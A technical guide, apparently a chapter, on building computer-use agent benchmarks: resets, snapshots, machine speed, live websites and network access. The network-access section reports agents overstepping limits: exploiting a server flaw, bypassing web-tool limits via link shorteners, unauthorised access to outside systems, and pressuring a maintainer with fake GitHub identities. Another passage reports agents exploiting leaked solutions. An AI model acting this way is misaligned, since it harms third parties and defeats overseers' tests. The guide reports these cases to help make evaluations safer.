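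Agents do take these routes in practice. Epoch AI observed Claude Sonnet 4 installing Python packages for spreadsheets, although its harness gave it no separate tool for running code. In *OSWorld 2.0*, terminal commands made up 24.7% of all actions and clicks made up 27.4%. GPT-5.5 put 78% of its effort into code, files and programming interfaces, while Claude Opus 4.7 put about 37% into these methods and about 37% into the graphical interface.

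Whether this is a problem depends on the test's purpose. A user who wants the blank cells filled will not mind a script, and a test of useful work should allow it. But a script can miss things the application would have handled or shown. In one *OSWorld 2.0* task, GPT-5.5 edited a spreadsheet's underlying code and overwrote a protected row instead of adding new purchases below. Sometimes the shortcut also breaks the instruction, as when Xie and colleagues asked an agent to cut a video clip with the image editor GIMP and it used a command-line program instead.

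A test of graphical skill needs to restrict what the agent's code can do. Shen and colleagues let the code control the mouse and keyboard, pause and repeat actions, but block the Python modules that edit files or run system commands. An agent may still be able to run commands using only keystrokes. In the GIMP example, the agent opened a terminal with a keyboard shortcut and typed its command there. A builder who wants to exclude this has to remove the terminal from the guest or check the trajectory for its use. Removing the terminal makes the desktop less realistic and rules out tasks that properly need one, so checking the trajectory is often the better choice. The builder can then report success rates with and without commands separately.

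### How machine speed enters the score

The same agent can get different scores on fast and slow machines. XLANG Lab reports that results correlated with machine performance, which it calls "seemingly absurd," but does not say how strongly. In its account of the repairs, the lab explains several ways this can happen.

A slow machine can spoil a task before the agent starts. In one task, the user wants a picture inserted at the cursor in a document. The setup script opens the document and presses the down arrow eight times, a hundredth of a second apart, to put the cursor on the ninth line. If the word processor is still loading, the keystrokes have no effect and the cursor is in the wrong place. The agent may then insert the picture at the cursor and still fail. XLANG Lab changed the setup to wait for the file to open before continuing.

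Cloud storage made this kind of delay worse. A new AWS machine fetches parts of its disk only when programs need them, so LibreOffice took a minute to open the first time. The maintainers reduced the disk image from 50 GB to 25 GB and adjusted the storage speed.

Slow applications also use up the agent's steps. In OS-Omni, an agent that sees a half-loaded window can choose to wait, but each wait counts towards the step limit. Waiting made up 13.9% of all actions in *OSWorld 2.0*, although slow machines did not necessarily cause all of it. Applications can also slow down when too many guests run on one server, because each guest gets less processor time. Doubling the number of environments to finish sooner may therefore lower the scores.

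The right length for the harness's fixed pause also depends on the machine. *OSWorld 2.0* waits three seconds after every action, which is probably plenty for opening a menu but too short for LibreOffice's one-minute start. Opus 4.7 averaged 318 single-action steps per task, so the pauses took up about 16 minutes of an average task. A shorter pause would save time on a fast machine, but on a slow one the harness might take the screenshot before the screen has finished updating. XLANG Lab had to adjust its delays repeatedly for different types of AWS machine.

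The published set-up should therefore include the machine type, the number of guests per server and the length of the pause. Before moving a benchmark to new machines, a laboratory can also replay known correct solutions on them. Shen and colleagues keep such scripted solutions to check their tasks. If a script passes on the old machines but repeatedly fails on the new ones, the set-up is the cause, and the laboratory can fix it before testing any model.

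## Set the starting state and restore it before every run

Every run leaves changes on the virtual machine, such as edited files, altered settings, new browser history and open windows. Before the next run, the harness has to reset the machine, which means clearing these changes and putting the next task's files and applications in place.

### What a snapshot stores

A snapshot can save the machine's disk alone, or the disk and the machine's running state. *Disk Images*, a chapter of the QEMU manual, describes the second kind, which contains every writable disk, the memory, and the state of the processor and virtual devices. When the harness loads it, the machine resumes from the moment the snapshot was taken, with the same programs running and any half-typed text still in place. A disk-only snapshot restores the files, but the machine has to boot again and the harness has to reopen every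 application.

VMware can take snapshots with or without the guest's memory. According to Broadcom's *Overview of virtual machine snapshots in vSphere*, restoring a snapshot with memory returns a running machine, while restoring one without memory returns a machine that is switched off. Memory snapshots take longer, and VMware freezes the guest while taking them. A disk-only snapshot of a running guest can capture the disk in the state a power cut would leave it in, so it is safer to shut the guest down first.

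What a snapshot needs to include depends on where the task's work is stored. *Returning to Development States* (2026) stopped a coding task partway through and compared three ways of starting the next agent. None of the five attempts from a clean machine succeeded. None succeeded from the changed code files alone either, because the success check needed a database that those files did not include. Four of the five attempts from the full snapshot succeeded, and in the fifth the agent had the database but stopped without applying the last change to it. On another task, restoring the files or replaying the earlier commands was enough in all four attempts. Desktop applications also keep data outside the user's documents, as Chrome does with its cookie database, so copying the original documents back does not fully reset the environment.

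Restoring a memory snapshot can also bring back outdated state, which the harness has to correct before the agent starts. Broadcom warns that going back to a snapshot may disrupt time-sensitive applications and restores old network addresses. Some virtual devices also don't restore properly, and QEMU lists USB as a particular problem. *OS-Wizard* (2026), a system in which agents explore specialised software, keeps the screen image in ordinary guest memory to avoid relying on restoring a virtual graphics card.

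### How an overlay works

Most runs change only a small part of the disk, so benchmarks use a copy-on-write overlay to save the time and space of copying the whole disk for each run. libvirt's *Disk image chains* explains that an overlay sits on top of an existing image and receives everything the guest writes from then on.

The disk consists of numbered blocks. When the guest reads a block, the virtualisation software reads it from the overlay if it is there and from the base image if not. When the guest changes a block, the software stores the new version in the overlay. An agent that saves a spreadsheet therefore adds a few blocks to the overlay and leaves the base unchanged. To reset the disk, the harness deletes the overlay and creates an empty one. Several guests can share one base, each with its own overlay, as long as nobody changes the base.

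Two mistakes can undo this protection. The first is to have the harness issue QEMU's commit command while using its temporary-write mode. That mode puts all changes in a throwaway file, but the command writes them into the original image, so every later run starts with the previous agent's changes. The second is to create an overlay without recording the base image's file format. The software would then have to infer the format from the disk's contents, which a malicious guest could alter to gain access to files on the host. For this reason, libvirt does not infer the format. Recording it matters more than usual here because an agent under test may have full control of the guest.

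An empty overlay restores files but not running programs. *OS-Wizard* restores both by saving each checkpoint as a pair, (Q, M), where Q is the disk with its overlays and M is a file containing the machine's memory. To return to a checkpoint, it stops the virtual machine, discards the working overlay, puts a new overlay on Q and starts QEMU with M. Q and M must be saved at the same moment because running programs keep information about the disk in memory. If the disk has changed since the memory was saved, a program may read the wrong data or damage files.

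### A snapshot for each task, or a shared base

The simplest design is to prepare each task by hand once, with the right files open and the windows arranged, and save a full snapshot. Xie and colleagues decided against this for OSWorld because each snapshot would store a lot of unnecessary hardware state and take up gigabytes. If each took 4 GB, 369 snapshots would need about 1.5 TB, and every laboratory would have to download them. Memory would presumably account for much of that space, since disk snapshots can share their unchanged blocks.

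OSWorld therefore uses a hybrid in which the harness restores a base snapshot shared by many tasks, then downloads the current task's files, opens applications and arranges windows. *ProSoftArena* (2026), which tests agents on 13 professional applications such as AutoCAD and Photoshop, follows the same procedure on Windows 11.

The hybrid is smaller and easier to maintain. A builder who updates Chrome changes one image instead of hundreds, and anyone can read a task's setup commands to see what its starting state should contain. But the harness has to rebuild that state for every run, and the setup can fail each time, whereas a full snapshot starts with the applications already open and loaded.

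A tester who plans many runs of one task can combine the two methods. The harness runs the setup once, the tester inspects the result, and the harness saves the disk and memory together, as *OS-Wizard* does. Every run then starts from that saved state. These checkpoints are harder to share because saved memory may not load on a virtual machine with a different configuration.

Copying a running desktop also takes time, which matters for agents that try several continuations of a task at once. *TClone* (2026) modifies the Linux kernel to copy the desktop's live processes without cloning a virtual machine's full state for each continuation. But virtual machines isolate the continuations more completely, so they remain the safer choice for ordinary test runs.

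### Setting up the bookkeeping task

OSWorld's setup has three stages, and the bookkeeping task uses all of them:

1. **Start the machine.** The snapshot gives a clean Ubuntu desktop with the applications installed and no receipts on it.
2. **Prepare the files.** An entry of type "download" pairs each file's web address with a destination, which for my_bookkeeping.xlsx and the receipts is the desktop.
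3. **Run the remaining commands.** An entry of type "open" gives the spreadsheet's path, and LibreOffice Calc opens it.

Other tasks need more work in the third stage. In one, the harness turns a presentation to page five and clicks the centre of the screen to return to the main view.

The bookkeeping setup lists commands to run but no condition that must hold before the agent begins. If Calc opens slowly or shows an error message, the commands may all run without producing the intended screen. The setup could wait for a window titled "my_bookkeeping.xlsx - LibreOffice Calc". That title is already in the scoring half of the same file, where the harness uses it to bring the window forward before saving.

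### Resets on different platforms

The means of restoring a clean baseline differ from one operating system to the next. Shen and colleagues had to use several in OS-Omni:

| Platform | How OS-Omni restores the baseline |
|---|---|
| Linux | Returns the virtual machine to a clean snapshot |
| Windows | Restores the virtual machine's storage from a master copy |
| macOS | Clones a baseline virtual machine |
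| iOS | Clones a prepared phone simulator |
| Android | Resets the emulator and prepares app and device data through Android's debugging tool |
| Web | Uses the Linux virtual machine, where the tasks run in Chrome |

A task that combines a desktop with a phone needs both devices reset. After restoring the baseline, the harness adds the task's data, including irrelevant files and records as distractors, and then arranges the applications. For the 18 applications that Shen and colleagues wrote, it also resets each application's data to a fixed set of records, adds the records for the task, and verifies the starting state before the agent takes control.

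Restoring a whole disk removes even changes nobody anticipated. A reset based on a list of applications removes only what is on the list, so a file the agent saved in an unexpected folder could survive. Builders who rely on such a list need to test it more thoroughly.

The method also determines how long a reset takes. macOSWorld runs on rented Macs in Amazon's cloud, and restoring one takes about 15 minutes. macOSArena, another Mac benchmark, copies a 40 GB disk image for every container and starts in about 5 minutes. *MacAgentBench* puts an overlay on a shared image of about 52 GB, and its guest starts within 30 seconds. Each running copy adds about 1 GB.

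For each task, the *MacAgentBench* harness launches a fresh container and boots the macOS guest inside it from a new overlay. A setup script then creates files, opens applications or fills databases. The agent works until it finishes or has taken 50 steps, and then an evaluation script checks the state of the machine. The harness destroys the container and its overlay afterward, so the next task starts from the clean base.

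Starting the machine for each of the benchmark's 676 tasks in turn takes under 6 hours at 30 seconds each and 169 hours, about a week, at 15 minutes each. For the faster method, users must obtain macOS themselves in line with Apple's licence, because *MacAgentBench* does not distribute it.

### When one task changes the next

Skipping the reset between tasks can save time, and the original Windows Agent Arena had no such reset. Bonatti and colleagues used a script to set up each task, but on Azure they created and deleted the virtual machines only once per experiment. A setup script adds what the next task needs but does not necessarily undo the last agent's changes.

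Suppose the agent changes the browser's download folder in one task. In a later task it downloads the right file but is marked as failing, because the success check searches the usual folder. Leftover changes can also raise a score, for example when an earlier agent has already installed the program or switched on the setting that a later task asks for.

The same agent could also score differently depending on how many machines a laboratory rents. The harness divides the 154 tasks evenly among the machines. With 154 machines, each task gets its own. With 50, about three tasks share each machine, and with only one, all the tasks share it.

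He, Jin and Liu (2025), in *Efficient Agent Training for Computer Use*, corrected this in WindowsAgentArena-V2, which keeps 141 of the tasks. It restores a snapshot before each task, and the snapshot includes some necessary software that the original lacked. They do not report how much interference had changed the original scores. Comparing scores on the two versions would not isolate that effect, because they also removed the infeasible tasks and corrected several success checks.

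An agent can also carry information from one task to the next in its own memory. *No Reset* (2026) gives agents sequences of tasks without resets, since people do not restore their computers after every job. In one pilot run, which the researchers excluded from their results, a faulty set-up had left the correct solutions to programming tasks in a hidden project history. The agents learned from early tasks to look there, and by the third task their success rate had reached 100%. This never happened when each task started afresh, because every reset erased what the agent had learned.

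An ordinary benchmark therefore has to reset any notes or conversation history the agent keeps, as well as the virtual machine. But the pilot run shows that resets can hide a fault in the environment. Before release, a builder could run some tasks in sequence without resets, only to look for leaked answers and other weaknesses. Scores from such a sequence are hard to interpret. *No Reset* uses fixed task orders and does not separate the effect of a damaged environment from those of faulty memory or reduced effort.

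### When setup does not finish

Restoring the right snapshot does not guarantee the right starting state, because the setup commands may fail. In the OSWorld task where the harness presses the down arrow eight times to place a cursor, the setup contained a race, meaning that the result depended on which of two events happened first. XLANG Lab traced the problem to the command that opened the document. It was non-blocking, so it returned as soon as it had sent the request, and the harness could press the keys before the document had opened.

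The repaired version uses a blocking call, which returns only when the operation has finished. A builder still has to decide what "finished" means, because the program may have started without showing a window, or the window may be visible while the document is still loading. *MacAgentBench* waits until the guest accepts a remote connection before it runs the setup script. This shows that the guest can receive commands, but applications the script launches may need a further wait.

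A readiness check tests a specific condition repeatedly until it holds or a time limit expires. For the cursor task, the harness could wait for a window with the document's name in its title and for the text to appear in the accessibility tree. It would then press the keys and confirm that the cursor had reached the ninth line, since the keystrokes might have gone to another window. The time limit must allow for the slowest normal start, and if it expires, the harness should restart the setup instead of letting the agent begin.

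Setup can also fail because a file is missing. OSWorld originally stored its starting files and reference answers on Google Drive, which temporarily blocked all downloads when demand was too high. XLANG Lab moved the files to Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets. A laboratory can avoid most of the remaining risk by keeping local copies and checking that each file is complete before a run.

He et al. found errors in the starting state of 10% to 30% of runs, depending on the hardware. The errors included unstable network connections, applications that did not launch and a slow system. An agent that would otherwise complete 70% of tasks scores 56% if a fifth of its runs start with such errors and it fails all of those runs.

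He and colleagues reduced the failure rate to below 5% by inspecting the machine before each run and restarting it up to three times if they found a fault. They combined fixed rules, which can check hidden state such as whether a file exists, with a language model, which may detect an unexpected dialog that no rule covers. If the faults were random and independent, three restarts would reduce a 30% failure rate to less than 1%. A task that still fails after that probably has a fault in its setup script, which more restarts will not fix.

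The tester also needs a rule for runs that never start properly. *LegacyWorld* (2026), which tests agents on older Windows software, reruns or excludes runs with infrastructure faults before calculating scores. It counts runs that the agent ended without success as failures. The tester should apply any such rule to the record of the starting state without looking at the score. Otherwise, the tester may look for setup faults only in the runs that went badly.

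### Identical or varied starting states

Starting every run from the same state makes comparisons between models fair, since no model gets an easier spreadsheet. But it also means each task is tested in only one form. If the same cells always appear in the same place, an agent may succeed because of a detail of that layout, or because its training data included the task.

AndroidWorld, the phone benchmark from 2024, has 116 task templates and fills in details such as names and dates at random. Bonatti and colleagues list the number of tasks per template as variable for AndroidWorld and as one for OSWorld and their own benchmark. WorkArena, a benchmark of office software on the web, has 29 templates with about 622 tasks each.

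A task can include random details, such as names and dates, and still be reproducible if the program generates them from a seed, a number that always produces the same sequence of random choices. Two laboratories that use the same seed get the same details, and a different seed gives a new version of the task. To compare two models, the tester runs both on the same list of seeds.

When a task's details change, the setup and the success check have to change with them. If a template asks the agent to move an appointment, the setup has to create an appointment with the chosen title, and the check has to look for that title. *MacAgentBench* uses a fixed set of variants, with four versions of each of 169 original tasks. It changes values such as file names and dates, updates the scripts to match, and uses a language model to reword the instructions. Both the values and the wording change between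 versions, so if an agent passes one and fails another, the tester cannot tell which change was responsible. The 676 tasks are also less varied than their number suggests, because each group of four has the same objective.

*SWE-Residual* (2026) starts coding agents on computers where another agent has already worked. For its terminal tasks, it records the first agent's commands, replays them on a fresh machine, and saves the files and running programs as a checkpoint. Each attempt gets its own copy, so the starting state is untidy but reproducible. Before using a checkpoint, the researchers confirm that the harness can connect, that an agent can run commands and work on the task, and that the success check still runs. Desktop benchmarks could use the same method to test how agents handle leftover files and half-finished work.

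Varying the starting state makes scores harder to compare when it changes the difficulty. A bookkeeping task with thirty receipts takes more work than one with three, and even cosmetic changes to the desktop can move a model's score slightly. For most benchmarks, it therefore makes sense to choose several starting states per task in advance, publish their seeds, and give every model the same set. The harness still has to restore each state exactly.

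### Testing the reset

A builder can test the reset before running any model:

1. **List the state that matters for each task.** Include whatever the success check reads, the files and settings that the agent will use, the open windows and the running programs. Leave out details that change at every start without affecting the task, such as process numbers.
2. **Record a reference.** Set up each task several times on a freshly built machine and save the listed state each time. Differences between these records show what varies without any interference. If something important varies, the setup script needs repair.
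3. **Run the tasks in different orders on one machine.** Use scripted solutions if they exist, because they make the same changes every time and cost little. Run the full list forwards and then backwards, so that for any two tasks, each comes before the other once. Add a few random orders to catch problems that depend on a combination of tasks.
4. **Compare the state before each run with the reference.** *LegacyWorld* already records the relevant state before every run so that its checks can find what the agent changed. The same record can reveal what an earlier run left behind. Comparing states works better than comparing scores, because an agent's scores vary from run to run even when the reset is perfect.
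5. **Make a mess on purpose.** Save a file in an unusual folder, change a system setting, leave a program running in the background and sign in to a website. Then reset the machine and look for all four. If the website still shows changes made during the run, they are on a remote server and need a separate reset.
6. **Confirm that setup finished.** Test the readiness conditions, save a screenshot, and run the success check before the agent does anything. An ordinary task should fail at this point. If it passes, either the setup did not create the problem that the agent is supposed to solve, or the check is wrong.

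The fourth and sixth steps add so little overhead that the tester can keep them for every scored run. If a model fails a task unexpectedly, the tester can check in the saved record whether the run started from the intended state.

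## Control websites, dates and network access

Restoring a snapshot does not reset the live websites and online accounts that a task uses. A site's owner may redesign a page, remove a function or start blocking automated visitors. The flight in a booking task eventually departs, and an account keeps any changes the last agent made.

### How a live website breaks a task

OSWorld's maintainers ran into most of these problems in its first 15 months. According to XLANG Lab, Speedtest.net removed the option to export results as CSV, which changed what one task required. Apple changed the URLs of its product comparison page. The car rental company Budget added a CAPTCHA, and Google's search page and some shopping sites blocked agents as bots. Access also depended on the machine's network address. NBA.com restricts visitors by location, and connections to the games shop Steam timed out.

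If a website blocks the agent, the agent can't do the task. A layout change may instead break the success check, even if it causes the agent no trouble. In one OSWorld task, the agent has to use TripAdvisor to find the cheapest hotel in New York for two adults next weekend. Epoch AI found that the check uses absolute XPaths, which locate an item by its position in the page's code, such as the second link in the third block. If TripAdvisor adds a banner above the results, those positions can shift. The check then reads the wrong item or finds nothing, and the agent fails even if it searched correctly.

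### How many tasks depend on live sites

In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) assessed ten benchmarks against a checklist. They found that website changes had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in OSWorld's Chrome section. They report that UI-TARS, then the best open-source agent on OSWorld, scored 28 percentage points too low as a result.

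They specify in their summary of findings that the 28 points apply to the Chrome section, but omit this in a later passage. The figure also looks like the largest possible loss. Thirteen tasks are 28% of the section's 46 tasks, so UI-TARS could lose that much only if it would have passed essentially all 13 with working checks. The same 13 tasks are worth about 3.5 points across all 369 OSWorld tasks, which is still more than the 2.5-point gap between Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 on the repaired version.

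Epoch AI found that about 10% of OSWorld's tasks, or roughly 36, rely on live data from the internet. This count includes tasks that could break but hadn't yet. Epoch AI reviewed the benchmark after the July 2025 repair, so the repair left much of this dependence in place.

Resetting a virtual machine clears the files on it but not online accounts, which reviews can easily overlook. The eight OSWorld tasks that use Google Drive therefore need a separate clean-up of the account. Zhu and colleagues give OSWorld full credit for clearing leftover data between runs because it uses virtual machines, but that reasoning doesn't hold for these eight tasks.

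### The OSWorld-Verified repair

OSWorld went through four rounds of checks, totaling more than 400 hours, before its release in April 2024. Users including OpenAI, Anthropic and Moonshot AI later helped identify the 300 or more problems that led to the July 2025 repair. About ten people spent around two months fixing them. If they worked full time, the repair took several times as many hours as the original checks. XLANG Lab concluded that reliable scoring takes more human effort than it had expected.

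Many of the repairs concerned ambiguous instructions or overly strict checks. The following changes dealt with the outside world:

| Problem | Repair |
|---|---|
| A site changed its layout | Updated the code that reads the page, or checked the page's web address instead |
| A web address varied slightly | Added an approximate comparison of addresses |
| A site blocked agents | Used a proxy or moved the task to a similar site, for example from SeatGeek to Ticketek |
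| A site demanded human verification | Gave the task a single fixed network address |
| Bookings were no longer available | Extended booking periods from four months to eight or more, and replaced unavailable venues |
| The instruction left the date unclear | Added date ranges and improved the calculation of relative dates |
| Google Drive blocked downloads of task files | Moved the files to Hugging Face |

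Where possible, the maintainers changed the check and left the instruction alone, so that new scores would stay closer to old ones.

Checking a page's address is usually more robust than checking its structure. A search site often puts the city and dates in the address, where they can survive a redesign. But sites also change their addresses, as Apple did. A correct address also doesn't show that the page loaded, because a CAPTCHA can appear at the same address as the hotel results.

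The maintainers also added a field that marks tasks whose environment may change. A tester can use it to report a second score without those tasks, which helps to show whether a drop in the score came from the agent or from changes to the web.

In hindsight, XLANG Lab would have monitored tasks continuously and built more simulated websites. Its first simulated pages were still unfinished at the July release. Monitoring is easiest with a scripted solution for each task, which the maintainers could run every night to find tasks that had stopped working. OSWorld had no such set of solutions when Zhu and colleagues assessed it.

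### Using live sites with changing answers

When a task uses a live website, the correct answer can change. The builder can tie the question to a past date and store the answer. This works for a share's closing price on a given day, which stays on record, but not for a paper's citation count if the site shows only the current total.

The check can instead fetch the current answer when it scores the run, as some OSWorld tasks do. The answer may change after the agent reads it, and the site may block the check as well as the agent. The harness should save the fetched value, the time and a copy of the page with each run, because nobody can reliably rescore the run later without that value.

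If a task uses a relative date such as "next weekend", the success check must calculate the dates from the same day as the agent. The two can get different dates if a run crosses midnight or if the guest and host are set to different time zones. Restoring a memory snapshot can also set the clock back to an earlier time.

Fixing the guest's clock at one date works reliably only when the builder controls every service the task uses. A live booking site uses its own clock and will not sell a room for a night that has passed. Browsers also compare a website's security certificate with the computer's date, so they may refuse to open secure sites if the guest's clock is off by months.

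A task's difficulty can vary with the date, even if its success check is perfect. For example, finding a cheap hotel may take longer during a holiday weekend than in a quiet month. To compare models on such tasks, a tester should run the models over the same days and alternate between them.

### Proxies and blocked visits

A proxy is a server that passes traffic between the virtual machine and the website, so the site receives requests from the proxy's network address. It can make every laboratory appear to be in the same country, and it may get past a block on a cloud provider's addresses. It cannot stop the site from changing, and it adds delay and can itself fail. The site may also block the proxy. XLANG Lab had proxy problems with TripAdvisor.

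Using a proxy also raises an ethical question, because it can help an agent get around a block on automated visitors that the site usually put there on purpose. Before using one, a builder should read the site's terms and look for another site that permits the test.

Zhu and colleagues recommend detecting interruptions to outside services and ending the evaluation if one occurs. On a desktop benchmark, the harness could open the required page before each run and postpone the task if it finds a CAPTCHA. Blocks that appear during a run are harder to classify, because the agent may have triggered them by clicking too quickly. The tester needs to set a rule for these cases before seeing any scores.

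### Frozen copies

A builder can avoid most of this drift by recording a site and replaying the recording. The harness saves the pages and the server's responses, then serves them locally in every run, so the site stays as it was when recorded.

Replaying a recorded website works well when the agent only has to look something up. But if the agent clicks a link or enters a search that nobody recorded, the copy may have no response. This problem is worse with recorded demonstrations. Purchases and messages are even harder to replay, because a later page has to show what the agent bought or sent. The recorded content also goes out of date, so it cannot test whether an agent can find today's news.

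### Self-hosted services in OSWorld 2.0

A self-hosted service is a working website that the benchmark runs itself. *OSWorld 2.0* has copies of common services such as e-mail, as well as sites made for a single task, such as a visa application. The paper gives the total as 31, but its appendix lists 48, probably because the 108 tasks do not need all 48.

Most sites have invented names, such as MailHub for Gmail and TeamChat for Slack. If the copy had kept Gmail's name, an agent that closed the tab might have opened the real Gmail and continued there. The new names also avoid trademark problems and the appearance of phishing.

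Each site stores its data in JSON, a structured text format. A run works as follows:

1. The setup writes the starting data, such as the messages already in an inbox, and starts the site in a container.
2. The agent opens the site in its browser and uses it as a person would. When it sends a message, the site adds a record to the data.
3. After the run, the success check reads the final data and any files the agent uploaded.
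4. A reset removes the data and files before the next run.

The check reads the site's records, so a change to the page's appearance won't necessarily break it. The builder can also see in those records whether the agent sent an extra message, which the final screen may not show.

A browser cookie identifies each user's data, so several agents can use the same copy of a site without seeing each other's work. But if an agent clears all its cookies during a task, the site may treat it as a new user and show none of its earlier work. A builder should test for this before including a task about browser privacy.

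The builder also has to keep the agent from reaching the interface that the harness uses to read and write the data. Otherwise, the agent might set the data to the correct final state without using the website. *OSWorld 2.0*'s reviewers look for shortcuts through programming interfaces and browser storage.

Self-hosted sites are less varied than the real web. A copy has only the functions its developers built, and its search results come from a much smaller collection. It usually has no advertisements or CAPTCHAs. An agent that knows Gmail well may find MailHub's layout unfamiliar. *OSWorld 2.0* partly makes up for this by letting agents search the open web, but any fact they find there can change.

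### Messages that arrive during a task

A benchmark that controls the e-mail and chat services can also change a task while the agent is working. Ten of the 108 tasks in *OSWorld 2.0* change this way. In one, the agent has to complete a purchase order using the budget rules and approved vendors its manager has posted in TeamChat. During the run, a new message makes an exception for one item, and a later message raises the hardware budget and changes the approved vendor. An agent that reads the channel only at the start will submit an incorrect order.

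On a live chat service, a tester would need a second account to send these messages and would have to delete them afterwards. With a self-hosted service, the harness can insert the same text in every run and remove it during the reset. The harness should log when each message arrived and when the agent submitted the form. If the agent used the old vendor, testers can then tell from the log whether it missed the correction or submitted the form before the correction arrived.

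These tasks are more realistic than tasks on a desktop where nothing happens unless the agent acts. But the conversation is scripted, whereas a real manager could phrase the correction differently or answer questions about it.

### Sites that software generates

Building and maintaining dozens of websites is expensive. *WebAnything* (Xie, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that rebuilds real websites automatically. The system produced 244 sites and 12,984 tasks that agents have run and that passed its acceptance checks.

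A component called the Explorer–Builder visits the real site in a browser. It records the pages' structure and appearance, and the images and other files they use. It also records each action as a triple (o_t, a_t, o_{t+1}), which contains the page before the action, the action and the page afterwards. The real site's server code is not available, so the Explorer–Builder writes new code to reproduce the behaviour it observed.

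A second component, the Independent Verifier, tests a frozen version of the copy but cannot edit it. If the copy behaves differently from the recorded evidence, the Explorer–Builder repairs the code. If the evidence does not show what should happen, the system goes back to the real site to find out.

Xie, Cai and colleagues examined 229 pairs of reports from the Explorer–Builder and the separate Verifier. The Explorer–Builder's own checks had passed in 219 pairs, but the Verifier found well-supported faults in 39 of the 229. On a copy of one site, Stashmedia, it found broken files and images that still came from the outside web.

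The method's recorded model calls cost an average of $2.63 per site across 84 sites. This figure excludes some calls and the cost of running the system.

Copied websites need separate tests for appearance and function. *WebAnything* compared its copies of five sites with those from WebHarbor, a project in which people and coding agents build copies together. Human judges preferred the overall likeness of *WebAnything*'s copies in 12 of 14 page states and called the other two ties. But WebHarbor's copies covered 80% of the tested capabilities, compared with 75% for *WebAnything*'s, and passed 76.7% of all tests, compared with 63.3%. If an agent fails because a button looks right but does nothing, the score doesn't measure the agent's ability, so builders have to test every function a task needs.

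Some evidence suggests that agents can learn general skills from these copies. After training on 5,856 trajectories, the small model Qwen3.5-9B gained 13.3 points on WebArena-Verified and 9.9 on REAL, two benchmarks that the researchers did not build. Both benchmarks also use controlled websites, so these gains do not measure how much the model would improve on the live web.

### Choosing among the methods

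| Method | What it controls | What it gives up or leaves uncontrolled |
|---|---|---|
| Live site, answer from a past date | The expected answer | Excludes questions about the present, and the site can still change |
| Live site, answer fetched at scoring | Keeps the expected answer current | Keeps most realism, but difficulty varies and the check may fail |
| Live site through a proxy | The visitor's apparent location | Keeps most realism, but the site can still change or block access |
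| Frozen copy | Pages and their content | Current information and any action nobody recorded |
| Self-hosted service | Pages, accounts, data and incoming messages | Functions nobody built and the scale of a real site |
| Generated copy | The same as a self-hosted service, with less manual work | The same, with a greater risk of functions that do not work |

Self-hosting the website is the best default for tasks in which an agent sends, buys, books or deletes something, because the harness can restore the data and mistakes affect only the test site. A frozen copy of the site is often sufficient when the agent only has to find information. Live sites are justified when the evaluation is meant to test how agents handle the current web. Scoring those tasks separately prevents changes to the sites from affecting the main result.

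### Network access as a safety decision

An agent on a live website can affect people who know nothing about the test. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, October 2026) describes several kinds of action that Claude should not have taken on real systems. Claude ran commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form, worked around restrictions on data, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its web tool. Some cases involved US government agency websites. Anthropic describes the real-world impact as minimal.

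*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic then suspended live web access in its internal evaluations. The suspension prevents similar accidents in those tests but does not address the cases that came from ordinary internal use.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a more serious incident in July 2026, during cybersecurity tests in which agents were deliberately given internet access and some safeguards were switched off. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs, and one agent used fake identities on GitHub to pressure a software maintainer to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI now requires evaluators to justify internet access.

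A test can also be online by mistake. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to outside systems. Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the machine to the open internet. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and missed one of the four cases. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as severe.

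Testing the connection before a run is much easier. The harness can try to reach several outside addresses from the guest, by both domain name and IP address, and cancel the run if any responds. The test should use the same account and network settings as the agent, because another program on the machine may have different permissions.

The incidents at AISI and in Anthropic's September report came from cybersecurity tests, so their rates do not apply to office work. But submitting a form is an ordinary desktop action. An agent asked only to find a rental car may continue past the search results and book one, and restoring the virtual machine will not undo the booking.

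A sensible default is to block the outside network and allow only the addresses a task needs. An allowed site may still accept posts or uploads, however. If a tester allows GitHub so that agents can download software, for example, an agent could also use it to contact strangers. Tasks that need such a site also need test accounts with no payment details or access to real contacts, as well as live monitoring that can stop the run.

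Blocking the outside network also prevents an agent from downloading the answers. OSWorld's harness keeps reference answers on the host, but the project publishes its files online. An agent with internet access could find the dataset and download the expected result, according to Epoch AI, although Epoch AI knows of no case in which one did. Testing a copied website with the outside network blocked also shows whether it still depends on the original, as the Stashmedia copy did.

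## Decide when an episode ends

An episode can end when the agent declares the task done or impossible, when it reaches a limit on steps or time, or when the test equipment breaks. The harness should record which of these happened as well as the final state, because an unfinished spreadsheet alone doesn't show whether the agent gave up after three steps or the model's servers went down.

### Scoring each ending

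| How the run ended | Score | Run it again? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent declared the task done | Result of the success check | No |
| The agent declared the task impossible | 1 if the task is infeasible, otherwise 0 | No |
| The run reached its step limit | Result of the success check | No |
| The run reached its time limit | Result of the success check | Only if an outage used up the time |
| The harness, the virtual machine or the model's service failed | None | Yes, unless the agent caused the failure |

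Testers can choose whether to apply the success check to a run that reached its limit. Under the rules that Xie and colleagues wrote for OSWorld and Bonatti and colleagues adopted for Windows, an agent that finishes the work but never says so can still pass. Under the stricter rule in *LegacyWorld*, a run that times out cannot count as a success. The lenient rule suits a test of whether the agent can do the work, while the strict rule suits a test of whether a user could leave the agent to work alone, because the user has to know when it has finished. A tester who records how each run ended can report results under both rules.

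A tester should rerun a broken run only if the agent didn't cause the failure, which isn't always obvious. In one *OSWorld 2.0* task, an agent saw that about 398 MB of disk space was free and downloaded 372 MB of audio files anyway, which filled the disk. If the machine had then crashed, the log would have recorded a failed virtual machine, and an automatic rerun would have given a careless agent a second chance. The tester should therefore read the last few actions before any crash. Refusals and malformed replies come from the model, so those runs stay in its results.

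An evaluation also needs a rule for whether to exclude runs that never produce a score or count them as failures. Claude Opus 4.7 has no score for one of the 108 tasks in *OSWorld 2.0*. Its 15 successes are 14.0% of the 107 scored tasks and 13.9% of all 108, so the choice hardly matters here. If ten scores were missing, the same 15 successes would be 15.3% of the scored tasks and still 13.9% of all 108.

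### How many steps to allow

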